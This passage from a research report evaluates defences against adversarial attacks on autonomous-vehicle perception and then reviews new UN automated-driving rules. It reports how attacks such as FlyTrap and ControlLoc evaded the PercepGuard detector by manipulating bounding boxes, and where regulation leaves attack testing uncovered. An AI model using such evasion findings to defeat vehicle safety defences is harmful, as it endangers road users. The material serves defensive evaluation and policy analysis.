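Only three of the eight defence papers in the 2022 survey included an adaptive attack. Nassi and colleagues applied existing attacks to their defence, and Liu and colleagues attacked the camera and LiDAR at the same time. Sun and colleagues designed new attacks against the physical assumption behind their defences, the most demanding of the three tests.

Adaptive tests have since become more common. Man and colleagues included them for PercepGuard, as did the LD3 paper. In *VOGUES*, Muller, Man and colleagues (2024) report that evading their defence requires image changes 30 times stronger than those in earlier attacks on object tracking. But not every study includes adaptive tests, and the AD² study of 2026 did not. These examples do not provide a success rate to compare with three in eight.

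A designer's own adaptive test can be too easy. PercepGuard detected at least 85.7 per cent of its designers' adaptive patch attacks, but *FlyTrap* (2025) reduced its detection rate to 2.8 per cent. This is below PercepGuard's 5 per cent false alarm rate, so it flagged attacked objects less often than harmless ones. FlyTrap targets systems that follow a chosen object by camera, which is a different task from driving, but ControlLoc evaded PercepGuard almost as completely in a driving stack. Both attacks manipulate the bounding box without having to make the system classify a car as a person.

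A defence can also resist attacks but raise too many false alarms to be usable, as VOGUES did in Ma and colleagues' tests with many objects. A useful evaluation therefore has to report the detection rate against adaptive attacks and the false alarm rate at the same settings.

Defences for sensor fusion are still scarce. Liu and colleagues published one in 2021 that compares stereo camera data with LiDAR data, so Khan, Islam and Hasan overstate the gap when they describe defences that consider consistency between sensors as absent. However, Shen and colleagues report that the defence by Liu and colleagues could not keep up with the frame rates of the sensors. Of the other eight defences in Shen and colleagues' survey, four added negligible delay, and the papers on the remaining four did not give enough information to judge their delay.

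### What regulators require

In June 2026, a UN forum in Geneva adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems under two international agreements. The rules became UN Regulation 185 under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules. The forum added the same requirements to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China but does not provide for mutual recognition, The Korea Herald reports.

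The newspaper quotes a UN official who expects the rules to take effect in January 2027. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) instead gives a date about a month after adoption. The dates may differ because there are two agreements.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) and WAM describe the evidence that a manufacturer must provide:

- an audited safety management system that covers the whole life of the driving system
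- results from simulation, test tracks and real roads, with evidence that the test environments are credible
- a safety case, which is a documented argument that the system can perform the whole driving task without unreasonable risk
- monitoring and reports after the vehicle enters service, supported by a recorder for safety-relevant data.

The system must also drive at least as well as a competent human driver. This standard could be relevant to several attacks in this report, because a competent driver would not stop permanently for two boxes beside an empty lane. But neither account lists misleading scenes or spoofed sensors among the required tests. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs covers performance in normal, critical and failure situations but adds no new obligations. An approval authority could treat an attack as a critical situation, but the category alone does not require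 manufacturers to test for attacks.

Monitoring cars in service is useful against ordinary faults, because engineers can estimate their frequency from past driving, but it provides weaker evidence about attacks. A scene that occurs by chance once in a billion kilometres may never appear in the records, but an attacker who finds it can recreate it every day. What the recorder stores also matters, because a list of detected objects would show a spoofed car as an ordinary car, while the original sensor data might reveal the false points.

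Other rules and standards separate security from safety. UN Regulation 155 and ISO/SAE 21434 cover vehicle cybersecurity. ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality, which concerns hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles. A printed patch belongs to both fields because it is placed deliberately, like a cyberattack, but exploits a limitation of a working detector without any break-in. If a manufacturer assigns the two fields to separate teams, neither team could end up responsible for such attacks.

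The UN forum also amended about 90 existing regulations in June so that they would still apply to automated vehicles. Regulation 155 was not on the list of proposed changes that the Council of the EU published before the meeting.

Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China is preparing its own mandatory standard, with more detailed technical requirements for Level 3 and Level 4. The draft was complete and awaiting approval in June, according to *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026). It includes standardised test scenarios, which make different cars easier to compare. These could cover roadside boxes or a false LiDAR object, but if the list is fixed, an attacker can choose a scene that is not on it.

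The UN rules do not cover assisted driving, so they leave out openpilot, Tesla's Autopilot and other Level 2 systems. These systems are far more common than robotaxis. 王 reports that more than 60 per cent of new vehicles in China already have advanced driver assistance.
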